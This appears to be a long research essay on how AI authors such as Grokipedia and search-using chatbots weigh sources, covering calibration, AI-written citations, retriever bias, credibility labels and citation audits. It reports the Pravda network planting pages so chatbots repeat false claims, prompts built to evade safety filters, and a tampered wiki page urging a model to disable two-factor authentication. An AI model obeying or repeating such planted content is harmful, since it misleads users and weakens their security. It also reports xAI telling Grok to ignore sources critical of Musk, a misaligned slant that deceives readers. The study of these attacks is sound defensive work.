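To tell whether a preference is a mistake, we need to know how reliable the sources are as well as how large the preference is. Before its extra training, Gemma 3 4B favoured government agencies over social media accounts by 3.4 points. Suppose a registry is right about birth dates 95% of the time and an account 70% of the time, and that one of their two dates must be correct. The earlier formula for weighing independent sources gives the registry's date a probability of 89%, so a model that started at 50% should move by 39 points, and Gemma's preference would be far too weak. If the registry is right only 75% of the time, the model should move by about 6 points, and Gemma's preference would be nearly right.

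Schuster and colleagues couldn't determine which is closer to the truth, because their sources were invented and had no record of accuracy. Khan and colleagues held the content constant, so neither text was more accurate, and they take no position on whether the preferences are desirable.

Song and colleagues found that, among the 20 sites each agent saw most often, preference scores were higher for sites whose results met more of the users' requirements, with correlations from 0.60 for hotels to 0.78 for products. The preferences therefore aren't arbitrary, but this doesn't show that the agents prefer accurate sources, because a paper can cover every topic in a request and still be wrong.

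*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* found that models changed their beliefs no more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones.

A direct test would need real claims with known answers, from sources with measured error rates. Li and colleagues' flight data, described earlier, would be one place to start. Researchers could show a model two websites that disagree about a departure time and record the probability it gives to each answer. If the model weighs the websites correctly, answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time.

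They could run the test once with only the websites' names in the prompt and once with each site's measured accuracy added. If the model did badly with the names alone but well with the accuracy figures, its operators could fix the problem by measuring their sources' accuracy and including the results in the prompt. If it did badly both times, they would need to calculate each source's weight outside the model, as reliability-aware RAG does.

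## What happens when sources are planted or written by AI?

An AI author can choose only from the pages its search returns, and some of those may be planted or written by AI. People plant pages so that AI systems will repeat their claims. In audits so far, AI systems have repeated planted claims mainly on subjects that almost nobody else had written about. AI-written pages are more common than planted ones, and made up about 16% of the readable pages that four chatbots cited in a 2026 audit.

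### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that target 49 countries and publish nothing original. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, count 3.6 million articles in 2024 and argue that the network is trying to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Their audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

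*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. In April 2025, the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, didn't publish the full set, and didn't separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own set of prompts had five from NewsGuard, five about similarly specific claims that appeared only on Pravda sites, and three about well-known falsehoods that reputable outlets had debunked. All 34 citations of Pravda came from the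 ten specific prompts.

The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects with little reliable coverage, rather than deliberate "grooming" of AI systems. But the two explanations overlap. Someone who publishes an invented detail about a secret laboratory creates a void and fills it at the same time, because no reliable source will have covered that detail. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to affect all kinds of prompt, but a flood of propaganda would work first on subjects where no reliable sources contradict it. Their results do suggest that the network had not changed what chatbots said about well-covered subjects.

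Data voids can also close. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal test of two claims NewsGuard had tested, including one that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Publicity about the claims may have prompted the articles that the chatbots needed.

Blocking the network's sites would have solved at most part of the problem, because only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda link. Gemini gave about two-thirds of those answers, while nearly all the citations of Pravda came from Copilot. The false claims may have reached Gemini through other websites or its training data.

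Planted material can also pass through a trusted site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites, which gave material from sanctioned Russian outlets a way into the encyclopedia.

### Pages written to promote a product

Companies also want chatbots to mention them, and some publish lists of the "best" products with their own at the top. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, analysed two million ChatGPT citations from November 2025 to February 2026 and found that 16.6% were to pages with "best" or "top" in their web address.

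ChatGPT's citations of these pages fell by 30% between December and January, and Wikipedia and Reddit gained share. But the lists' share fell by only 2.3 percentage points over the whole period, so the one-month figure probably overstates the change. The count includes honest reviews, so it doesn't measure how often self-promotion works. Still, it shows that an AI author writing about a company or product will find many pages that may have been written for commercial reasons.

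Encyclopedias are part of this market too. In October 2026 the trade site Everything-PR published *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, which compares how the two encyclopedias treat brands and corrections.

### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2 was citing Grokipedia. According to 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*, the model cited it nine times in response to more than a dozen questions. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* says the subjects included the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company and the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in a libel case about Holocaust denial.

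GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia on better-known controversies, such as the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, according to Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?*. As with Pravda, the model cited it on topics where it had fewer other sources. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that its search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's content was also appearing in Claude's answers.

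beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes an early count by the analytics company Ahrefs, which found Grokipedia in 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2%. Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million, or about 21%. An analyst at another company, BrightEdge, said that ChatGPT often listed Grokipedia among its first sources, while Google's AI Overviews usually cited it alongside several others.

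The March 2026 totals described earlier come from *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), published by Ahrefs. Across several AI systems, Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations as Grokipedia, but it had 1,615 times as many visits from search engines. Grokipedia is therefore much more prominent in AI answers than you would expect from its readership. Everything-PR was still using the March totals in October, and we don't know whether Grokipedia's share of citations has grown since.

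### How an error returns as confirmation

People were creating false confirmation long before chatbots. In 2008 an American student added a made-up name for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to Wikipedia's article on the animal: "the Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of them as evidence for it. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in 2011.

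An AI encyclopedia can start the same loop. The error in the Grokipedia article that merged Adair with a baseball coach, for example, could spread like this:

1. Grokipedia says that a Pulitzer-winning journalist spent 19 years in minor-league baseball.
2. Someone asks a chatbot which Pulitzer winners played professional baseball. It finds little else on the subject and cites Grokipedia.
3. A blogger copies the answer into a list of surprising careers without saying where it came from.
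4. Grok searches for evidence when it next revises the article, finds the blog, and adds it as a citation.

There is no sign that this happened to the error about Adair. But chatbots do cite Grokipedia on obscure questions, and Grokipedia has cited itself and conversations with Grok.

As with the copied guidebooks, the harm comes from counting each copy as new evidence. If an AI author treats the encyclopedia, a saved copy of the chatbot's answer and the blog as independent sources, it will become more confident in the claim even though nobody has checked it. A bias toward repeated claims could have a similar effect.

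### How much of what chatbots cite is AI-written?

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The chatbots cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and the AI-text detector Pangram classed about 16% of those as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

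The true shares may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts people wrote before ChatGPT existed, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. ChatGPT's percentage also seems to include pages that the researchers couldn't read. If ChatGPT had a typical number of those pages, leaving them out would put its share at about 10%.

These figures describe who or what wrote the pages, not whether they are accurate. Some of the flagged pages were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers. A sound paper whose English a scientist polished with a model is a better source than a careless blog post written unaided. The concern is that readers can't tell which pages someone has checked. The researchers looked for a disclosure of AI use on 200 flagged pages and found none.

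### Do search systems and models favour AI-written text?

If a search system ranks AI-written pages above equally good human ones, errors in those pages will spread further. In early experiments, neural retrievers, which search by comparing the meaning of texts rather than matching keywords, did rank AI-written text higher. Researchers had a model rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, mixed the two versions, and checked which the retriever ranked higher.

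Newer work confirms that result for the retrievers in those experiments but traces it to their training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) points out that all the retrievers it retested had trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions matched with relevant passages. It then compares one retriever, Contriever, with and without that training. The table shows how often the top result was the human or AI version of the right passage.

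| Test collection | Training on MS MARCO | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | No | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| Scientific claims | Yes | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Questions from Google users | No | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Questions from Google users | Yes | 25.9% | 32.5% |

The training reversed Contriever's preference on both collections. Other retrievers that had not had this training had mixed preferences. Training on AI-written passages also produced a strong preference for AI text, so the problem could grow as AI writes more of the web and therefore more of the training data.

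Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI-written text on every collection, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. General-purpose and unsupervised retrievers showed no consistent preference.

Huang and colleagues think that passages labelled relevant in the training data also tend to be more fluent and use more specific words, so retrievers learn to give higher scores to text with those qualities, including AI-written text. The evidence for fluency is weak. Fluency's correlation with the retrievers' scores was only 0.02 to 0.03, and Xion and Nejdl's test of the same idea gave results close to chance. The training clearly matters, but it is less certain what the retrievers learn from it.

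A preference that a retriever learns in training is easier to fix than one built into the retrieval method. Huang and colleagues reduced it by balancing the style of relevant and irrelevant passages during training, and by removing the part of the retriever's calculations that tracks style. Adding keyword search might also help, because its preferences vary, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). These tests used open retrievers, so they don't show how Google or OpenAI ranks pages.

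Language models can also favour AI text when they choose between documents. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that models usually preferred AI-written descriptions of products and papers to human ones. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data from the published version of that study. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

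Żatuchin also tested whether each model favoured its own writing, and estimated an advantage of 1.9 percentage points, though the data were consistent with no advantage. The models therefore seem to have similar preferences, so asking a second model to choose wouldn't correct the first one's preference. The tests used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many of their choices depended on the order of the options.

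Choosing an attractive description is also different from deciding which source is right. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that a bias in grading did not carry over when models answered from retrieved passages. An experiment by Tan and colleagues, however, found that models favoured their own passages. But as Żatuchin notes, such a passage repeats the answer the model would give anyway, so the model may be favouring the answer rather than the style. For an AI author, the bias in search is therefore the better-supported concern.

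### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia's editors generally don't accept AI output as a source unless a reliable publisher has checked it. They also forbid citing Wikipedia itself, or sites that copy it, as evidence for a fact. Grokipedia fails on both grounds, because Grok wrote it and many of its articles copy Wikipedia.

English Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI-written contributions in stages. In August 2025 editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had checked the AI's output, such as references that don't exist. In November they adopted a guideline against using language models to write articles from scratch. Since March 2026 the site has prohibited using them to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still use a model for basic copyediting of their own writing and, under certain conditions, for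 translation.

The ban protects readers from unsupported text, but AI errors can still enter through cited sources, as when a volunteer writes every word by hand but cites a blog that copied a chatbot. The ban is also hard to enforce, since a detector that misses three in ten AI-written articles will also miss some AI-written contributions.

### Do the defences work?

Tracing a claim to its first publication is the best defence against loops. When a site like Pravda republishes a claim, tracing leads to the original outlet, which the author can then judge. Tracing fails when someone omits a claim's source, as the blogger did in the Adair example. Copy detection may find the connection, but it has little to match if the page has been rewritten and shares only a single error with the original.

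Dates can help when a claim can't be traced to its original source. Grokipedia launched on 27 October 2025, so a page from before that day can't have copied it. An archived copy is better evidence of a page's age than the date printed on it. Older newspaper profiles and baseball records would show that the journalist and the coach are different people. This check doesn't work for recent events, and an old source can still be wrong.

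Discounting recent, unknown sites would reduce the influence of many planted pages, but also of many legitimate ones. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, 97% of the AI-written pages came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. Yet if the readable pages were spread across sites as the citations were, about four in five pages from the less-cited sites were not AI-written. These would include pages from local newspapers and pages like the retired engineer's. Discounting unknown sites also wouldn't reduce the influence of a planted claim that has reached Wikipedia.

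An AI author can test a claim by asking who else would have reported it if it were true. If Ukraine's president had banned a social network, there might be a 95% chance that a major news agency would have covered it. If no agency did, and none would have reported a false claim as fact, the lack of coverage cuts the odds that the claim is true by a factor of 20. But a major agency would almost never report the opening of a small lighthouse, so a lack of coverage is very weak evidence against a claimed opening date. An AI author can therefore be strict about sensational claims on unknown sites without rejecting every obscure fact. If it can't find adequate evidence, it can leave the claim out, which is easier for an encyclopedia than for a chatbot that has to answer a question.

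Refusing to cite AI encyclopedias is the easiest of these defences. It would have prevented all nine of GPT-5.2's citations of Grokipedia in *The Guardian*'s test. An author loses little by following this rule, because they can still use Grokipedia to find sources, then open them and cite the ones that support the claim. The rule doesn't exclude pages that copied Grokipedia without crediting it, so the author still needs to trace claims and check dates.

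AI systems should judge a page by whether a named person or publisher checked it and would correct any errors, rather than refuse every page written by AI. Detectors miss too many AI-written pages for a ban to work, and a ban would also exclude sound papers whose authors used a model to improve their English.

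## What rules should an AI author follow in choosing sources?

An AI author that excludes planted pages and AI encyclopedias still has to choose among the remaining sources. It could follow human-made lists of reliable sources, judge each document by the evidence in it, trust sources according to their track records, or present rival sources and let readers choose.

### Four rules and their weaknesses

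Wikipedia's editors follow a list that rates the reliability of sources, and the researchers who compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia used it as their standard. An AI author that adopted the list would benefit from years of debate between people with opposing views. Publishers could also look up why the encyclopedia avoided their work. The main objection is that lists cover too little, since most of Wikipedia's citations lead to sites that the list doesn't rate. Larry Sanger also complains that the ratings reflect politics, which would matter more if an AI system applied them to millions of articles with nobody arguing for exceptions.

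Liao and Cao lean towards judging documents on their evidence, since they treat it as a failure when a model gives an outlet's name more weight than an article's sourcing. This rule works best for a good page with no reputation, such as the retired engineer's account of a machine. It can also work for whole outlets, since the system that read articles without knowing their publishers agreed with professional raters on 92% of outlets. But a document can't prove that its author is honest. The sentence "I checked the harbour board's logbook, which gives 1876" reads the same whether or not the writer opened the logbook, and a language model can produce a page of such sentences in seconds.

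The philosopher Alvin Goldman recommends using track records, and Google's researchers tried to calculate something similar for millions of websites. A track record measures accuracy directly, and a small one can be enough, as Berti-Equille's test with 20 known answers showed. But most sources have no record on the kind of claim at issue. Someone could also publish accurate weather reports for a year to earn trust for one false story.

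xAI has told Grok to present rival sources on contentious topics, and Wikipedia's editors do so when reliable sources give different birth dates for a living person. Readers can then see that there is a dispute, and they don't all inherit one model's mistake. But people consult an encyclopedia because they know less about the subject than its author should, so they are badly placed to choose between sources. The author also has to decide which sources count as rivals. If it presents a forum's date of 1874 and the logbook's date of 1876 as equals, it has already made a judgment, and a bad one.

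An AI author can combine these rules, because a source's reputation matters mainly where the author can't check the claim itself. If a local newspaper gives the lighthouse's opening date without explanation, the author has to rely almost entirely on the newspaper's record, but that record hardly matters if the newspaper prints a photograph of the logbook page, where the author can read the date. When good sources still disagree after the author has checked what it can, the author should show readers both accounts.

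### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI give their models detailed rules about whether to obey a web page, but only general advice about whether to believe it.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Anthropic wants Claude to use good judgment when evaluating "conversational inputs", which include search results and documents. Claude can reasonably trust an established programming tool unless clear evidence shows it is faulty, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The passage doesn't explain how to recognise such a website.

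When one copy of Claude directs others, Anthropic wants it to treat their reports as conversational inputs. A lead research agent that did this would question a sub-agent's summary as it would a web page, rather than accept it because another copy of Claude wrote it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company rewrote in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

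*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on how models should use context, including files and the results of tools. OpenAI doesn't want a model to use such material "merely because it is available", and asks it to weigh the benefit against risks such as stale information and misreading. The section is mostly about what a model remembers of its users, but the same rule would be sound for citations too. For example, Grokipedia got Steven Pruitt's job wrong by relying on his out-of-date LinkedIn profile.

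The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave web pages and other tool results no authority, so a model should ignore an instruction on a page unless someone entitled to instruct it had said otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version, which also lists manipulation by third parties among its main risks. These rules protect against hijacking but don't determine what is true. A medical journal may be the best evidence about a drug even though it has no authority to instruct a model. For judging evidence, the October 2025 version's only guidance was to fill gaps from "trusted external sources", with web browsing as one example.

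One of OpenAI's 2025 examples comes closer to practical advice. A user asks the model to follow the security updates on a company's internal wiki, but someone has tampered with the page so that it recommends turning off two-factor authentication. The model should notice that this contradicts normal practice and check with the user. An AI author could apply the same test when a usually reliable source publishes something unusual for that source. The AI would also need harder examples, such as a careful newspaper that gets a date wrong. Mowshowitz criticises the new Model Spec for adding many examples whose answers are too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

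xAI has been more specific about sources and has changed its instructions often. Fortune (2025) reported the first instruction in the table, a later article in Fortune (2025) reported the next two, and The Decoder reported the rest.

| Date in 2025 | What xAI told the Grok chatbot |
|---|---|
| February | To "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" |
| About May | Not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media |
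| Early July | To "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" |
| 11 July | To "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media" |
| 15 July | xAI reversed course and restored an earlier set of instructions |

The February instruction was the worst because it rejected sources for their conclusions. It would have treated a well-documented accusation against Musk the same as a false one. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking for confirmation, and xAI withdrew it after users noticed.

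The early July instruction is partly sound. Opinion is weak evidence of fact, and Wikipedia's editors also reject opinion pieces as sources for facts. But xAI singled out the media, and a company's blog or a government's statement can be just as slanted. A model that discounts only the media will give those other sources more weight than before.

The Decoder reports that xAI told Grok 4 to seek a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. Sources from the parties to a dispute show what each side claims, but they are often poor evidence of who is right. Grok had been searching for Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI then added an instruction, which Willison quotes, that Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

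In another new line, xAI told Grok that third-party sources "cannot be trusted" on Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. This rule may stop a chatbot from adopting a joke people have posted about it, but in an encyclopedia article about Grok it would exclude every independent test of the model. xAI wrote these instructions for the chatbot and may give Grok different ones for Grokipedia.

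### Teaching a model to use reliability labels

Instructions like these leave the model to work out which sources are reliable. Developers could instead estimate each document's reliability, label the document with that estimate, and train the model to use the labels.

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, calling it credibility-aware generation. They labelled retrieved text as having high, medium or low credibility, based on its relevance, its date or the trustworthiness of its source. They gave GPT-3.5 questions with labelled documents and had it write explanations that used the labels to reach the right answer, then trained smaller open models to produce similar explanations. The trained models answered more accurately than models using ordinary RAG, and lost less accuracy as the researchers added more misleading or irrelevant documents.

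An AI author would need to judge separately the qualities that these labels combine. A document can get a low label for being off topic, even if everything in it is true. An old document may be a poor source on who runs a company today but the best one on who founded it.

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses credibility scores without retraining the model. It adjusts attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of a text influences the model's next word. The researchers identified the parts of this mechanism through which false documents had the most influence, and reduced the attention those parts gave to documents with low scores. On two sets of general-knowledge questions with false documents mixed in, this improved the performance of three open models by more than 20% and worked better than additional training.

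More recent work uses labels at other stages. For example, the 2026 system for reranking health documents, described earlier, applies its scores before the model reads anything. All these methods depend on someone supplying good labels, because a model that has learned to follow labels will also follow wrong ones.

A simple calculation shows how much damage wrong labels can do. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and another 60%, they make their mistakes independently, and they disagree on a yes-or-no question. The better source is then right about 86% of the time:

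0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.857

A model that always follows correct labels will therefore be right in 86% of these disagreements. If someone swaps the two labels, it will be right in only 14%. If a random fifth of the label pairs are swapped, it will be right about 71% of the time, which is still much better than guessing.

However, mistakes in labels are usually not random. If the labeller underrates every regional newspaper, the overall score might stay at 71% even though articles on local history are nearly always wrong where sources disagree. Developers should therefore test labels separately for each subject and type of source. They should also include the reason for each label, so that the model can ignore the label when the reason doesn't apply. "Low: sells the product it reviews" is a good reason to doubt a source's review, but not the launch date it gives.

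### One contested claim, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an AI author writing about street lighting reads that new LED lamps cut burglaries by 30% in a town called Norbridge. Ten news sites repeat the figure, but a criminologist on television has called it nonsense.

The author first has to work out what kind of claim this is. It combines a count (burglaries fell by 30%) with a cause (the lamps reduced them). Police records can support the count, but the cause needs a comparison with similar streets. Some evidence supports starting here, because many of the conflicts between stock-market websites came from different definitions rather than errors. The author must judge how finely to divide a claim.

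Next, the author looks for the original source. All ten stories came from a press release by the town council, which summarised a study in a journal. According to the study, burglaries fell from 60 to 42 a year on the streets with new lamps. On similar streets with old lamps, they fell from 50 to 40, but the press release left this out. If the relit streets had followed the same trend, they would have had 48 burglaries, so the lamps can account for a fall of at most 12.5%, not 30%. The evidence for going back to the original source is indirect and comes mainly from Hirsch and colleagues' finding that original extracts seemed to help the final writer more than notes did.

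The author then asks whether the study is suited to the claim and how many independent sources there are. The researchers used police records, which are suitable for counting reported burglaries. A lighting company paid for the study, which is a reason to look closely at how the researchers chose the comparison streets, but not to reject the counts. The ten news stories add no evidence because they all repeat the press release. The evidence for treating copies as one source is strong, since doing so made even a plain vote on the flight data more accurate. Nobody has a formula for how much to discount a study because of who paid for it, so the author has to rely on judgment alone.

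After this, the author checks for corrections and retractions. For a scholarly paper, it can look at the journal's page and search the Retraction Watch database, a free list of papers that publishers have withdrawn. Here the journal has published a correction because the police had missed three burglaries on the relit streets. Burglaries there fell to 45, not 42, which is only 6% below the expected 48. With so few burglaries, the standard 95% range runs from 47% fewer to 65% more, so the study can't show whether the lamps helped.

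An AI author has to check for corrections and retractions every time it uses a paper, because a model that learned about the paper in training may not know of a later notice. It should also check the studies that a source depends on, since a review can rest on a trial that was later retracted. The reason for a retraction matters, because invented data destroys a paper's value as evidence, but a journal may also retract a sound paper because its authors had already published it elsewhere. These checks are justified without much experimental support, since a notice is often decisive and takes seconds to find. The absence of a notice is much weaker evidence that a source is reliable, since journals can be slow to issue notices and many websites never publish corrections.

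The criminologist's remark gave no evidence, so the author now looks for the strongest source on the other side. It searches for studies that found no effect and finds a larger one, covering 40 towns, in which burglaries fell no faster on relit streets. No lighting company paid for it. The author still has to judge whether those towns resemble Norbridge. Searching deliberately for the opposite view seems necessary, because in tests more than half of the answers that GPT-5's deep research mode gave to leading questions were one-sided. But those tests don't show that such a search makes answers more accurate.

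Finally, it decides whether to state the claim as fact, attribute it to someone or omit it. If p is the probability that the claim is true, it is worth stating when

p × benefit if true > (1 − p) × harm if false

So p must be greater than harm / (benefit + harm). If a false statement would do four times as much harm as a true one would do good, the author should be at least 80% sure. For an accusation where the ratio is 99 to 1, it should be at least 99% sure. The benefit and harm are matters of judgment, and a model's estimate of p may be poor.

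In this case, the AI author can state that recorded burglaries on the relit streets fell from 60 to 45, but not that the lamps caused the fall. In an article about Norbridge, it could write that the council credited the lamps, then give the results from the comparison streets and the larger study. In a general article on street lighting, it should leave Norbridge out and cite the larger study.

Under Wikipedia's ban on original research, the author couldn't publish its own 95% range, but it could still use the range to decide what to leave out. Attribution also needs care, because "The council credited the lamps" is true even if the lamps did nothing. An author could fill an article with sentences like this and still mislead its readers.

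### Subjects that established sources neglect

Books and newspapers barely cover many village crafts, small languages and obsolete machines, so an AI author that insists on those sources will leave these subjects out. Readers are less likely to notice a missing article than a wrong one. But accepting weaker sources for every subject would be dangerous, because planted claims work best where there is little other coverage.

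It is usually better for an AI author to narrow a claim than to lower the standard of evidence. Suppose the retired engineer writes that a machine's gearbox often failed and that the manufacturer hid this from customers. The AI author could write that the engineer, who maintained the machines for 13 years, remembers frequent gearbox failures. It should omit the accusation against the manufacturer unless it finds other evidence, such as letters or court records.

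The author can also check the page against other sources where they overlap. If the engineer gives 12 dates and serial numbers that a museum catalogue also lists, and all 12 match, that is good evidence of care. A source that was right only 70% of the time would match all 12 about once in 70 attempts. But the engineer might have copied them from the catalogue, and memories of how often a part failed are less dependable than serial numbers. The author has to judge whether this is enough for an encyclopedia, and should state in the article that it relies on one person.

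### Institutions that are wrong or captured

Official bodies can make honest mistakes. In March 2020, the World Health Organization posted that COVID-19 was not airborne, a position it later changed. An institution can also come under the control of people who don't want it to tell the truth. In 1948 the Soviet academy of agricultural sciences endorsed Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity, and geneticists who disagreed lost their jobs.

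An AI author that always defers to institutions would have repeated both errors, but one that trusts its own analysis over theirs would probably make many more. Suppose an institution is right about 95% of the yes-or-no questions in its field, the model is right about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the institution will be right about 83% of the time.

This calculation changes if political pressure has captured the institution and reduced its accuracy on one subject to 60%. It will then be right in only 27% of its disagreements with the model. The author therefore needs to know whether the institution is captured on that subject. The disagreement itself is poor evidence of capture, and a model that treated it as sufficient could dismiss any institution that disagreed with it.

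Better evidence would be that the institution punishes dissent, refuses to release its data, or contradicts experts it can't pressure. Soviet biologists' agreement with Lysenko was weak evidence once they could lose their jobs for disagreeing, for the same reason that a blind follower's agreement adds nothing to a guru's claim. Geneticists in other countries were much better sources. There is no tested method for weighing these signs, so an AI author depends on judgment here more than in most other decisions.

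Even when an AI author has good evidence of capture, it should cite the experts who disagree instead of relying on its own analysis. In March 2020, it could have reported the World Health Organization's position, with its date, alongside the objections of scientists who study airborne particles. Readers would then have known what the official advice was and that there were serious reasons to doubt it.

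A company can also distort its AI author's choice of sources, as xAI did with its February 2025 instruction to Grok. Developers should therefore never tell a model to reject sources because they criticise a particular person or company. They should also publish their instructions about sources, since users discovered xAI's instruction only because they could read it.

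## How can source choices be measured across millions of articles?

Nobody can read all the citations in a large encyclopedia. If six million articles have ten citations each, someone who checked one a minute for eight hours a day would need about 340 years. Auditors can have a program score every citation, or have people check a sample. Programs are fast, but every available score misses some kinds of bad source, and most citations lead to sites that nobody has rated. A sample of a few thousand gives a good estimate of common faults but may miss rare ones entirely. Auditors therefore need programs to show people where to look, and some random checks to find what the programs miss.

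### Five measures

| Measure | What the auditor counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a rating list | Citations to sites with each verdict | Unlisted sites, and differences between pages on one site |
| Average reliability score | The mean score of the cited sites | A few very bad sources among many good ones |
| Source profile | The share of citations to each type of source | Whether the sources are accurate |
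| Citation support | Claims that the cited page contains | Poor sources, and good sources that are wrong |
| Independent origins | Separate sources behind a claim, after merging copies | Copying that leaves no trace, and whether the origin is right |

In the earlier hypothetical example, ten news stories repeated the claim that new street lamps cut burglaries by 30% in Norbridge. An article that cites all ten could score well on every measure except the last. The newspapers have good ratings, news is a respectable type of source, and every story contains the figure. But all ten stories came from one press release, so the claim has only one origin.

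None of the comparisons of Grokipedia with Wikipedia counts independent origins, probably because this measure is the hardest of the five to automate. A program could group pages that share wording, link to the same document or repeat the same odd mistake, and then count the groups. It would miss some copying, so its count would usually be too high. A text search is enough for one special case, finding Grokipedia's links to itself or to Grok's conversations.

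Averages can hide the worst sources. Ten citations to sites that score 0.7 have the same average as nine to sites that score 0.77 and one to a site that scores 0.07. The result also depends on whether the auditor averages over sites or citations. Ben Avraham and colleagues have a language model score each cited site from 1 to 10, but they count each site only once per report. If a report cites a leading journal (10) once and a forum (2) forty times, its average is 6, but it would be 2.2 if every citation were counted.

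### Most citations have no rating

According to the figures in *What did Elon change?*, only about 16% of Wikipedia's citations are to sources that its perennial sources list rates as generally reliable, generally unreliable or blacklisted. Most of the others are to sites that aren't on the list.

The unrated citations could easily change the result. If one in twenty of them led to an unreliable source, the unreliable share of all Wikipedia citations would rise from about 3% to about 7%. For the same reason, Baigutanova and colleagues call their estimate of risky citations, under 1%, a lower bound.

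Coverage is even lower for ordinary articles. In March 2022, only 20.1% of the English Wikipedia's 6.5 million articles cited any of the 356 sites then on the list, so the rest couldn't be scored. Coverage was higher in *What did Elon change?*, where 41.1% of articles cited at least one generally reliable source, but the list had grown by then and these were mostly popular articles. They made up about 12% of the English Wikipedia but received 69% of its page views.

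Combining Wikipedia's list of source ratings with Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) would cover many more sites than either list alone, since D'Ignazi and colleagues found that MBFC rates only 272 of the 1,156 sites on Wikipedia's list. But the two lists' ratings agree only weakly on the sites they share, and Wikipedia's editors rate MBFC itself as generally unreliable. A combined score would mix two standards, and an encyclopedia could appear to improve just by citing more sites from the more lenient list.

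An encyclopedia could also appear to improve by replacing badly rated sources with unrated ones that are just as bad. Auditors should therefore always report the share of unrated sources next to the score.

### When two classifiers disagree

Source profiles don't have this problem, because a language model can sort any citation by type. Mehdizadeh and colleagues tested this on 400 citations already sorted by their main classifier, Gemini Flash 3.6, with 50 from each of their eight categories. A second model, Claude Opus 5, sorted them again and agreed with the first on 81.8%. Two people then classified 200 of them.

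| | Where the models agreed | Where the models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that both people classified | 150 | 50 |
| The two people gave the same answer | 135 | 15 |
| The main classifier matched that answer | 134 | 3 |

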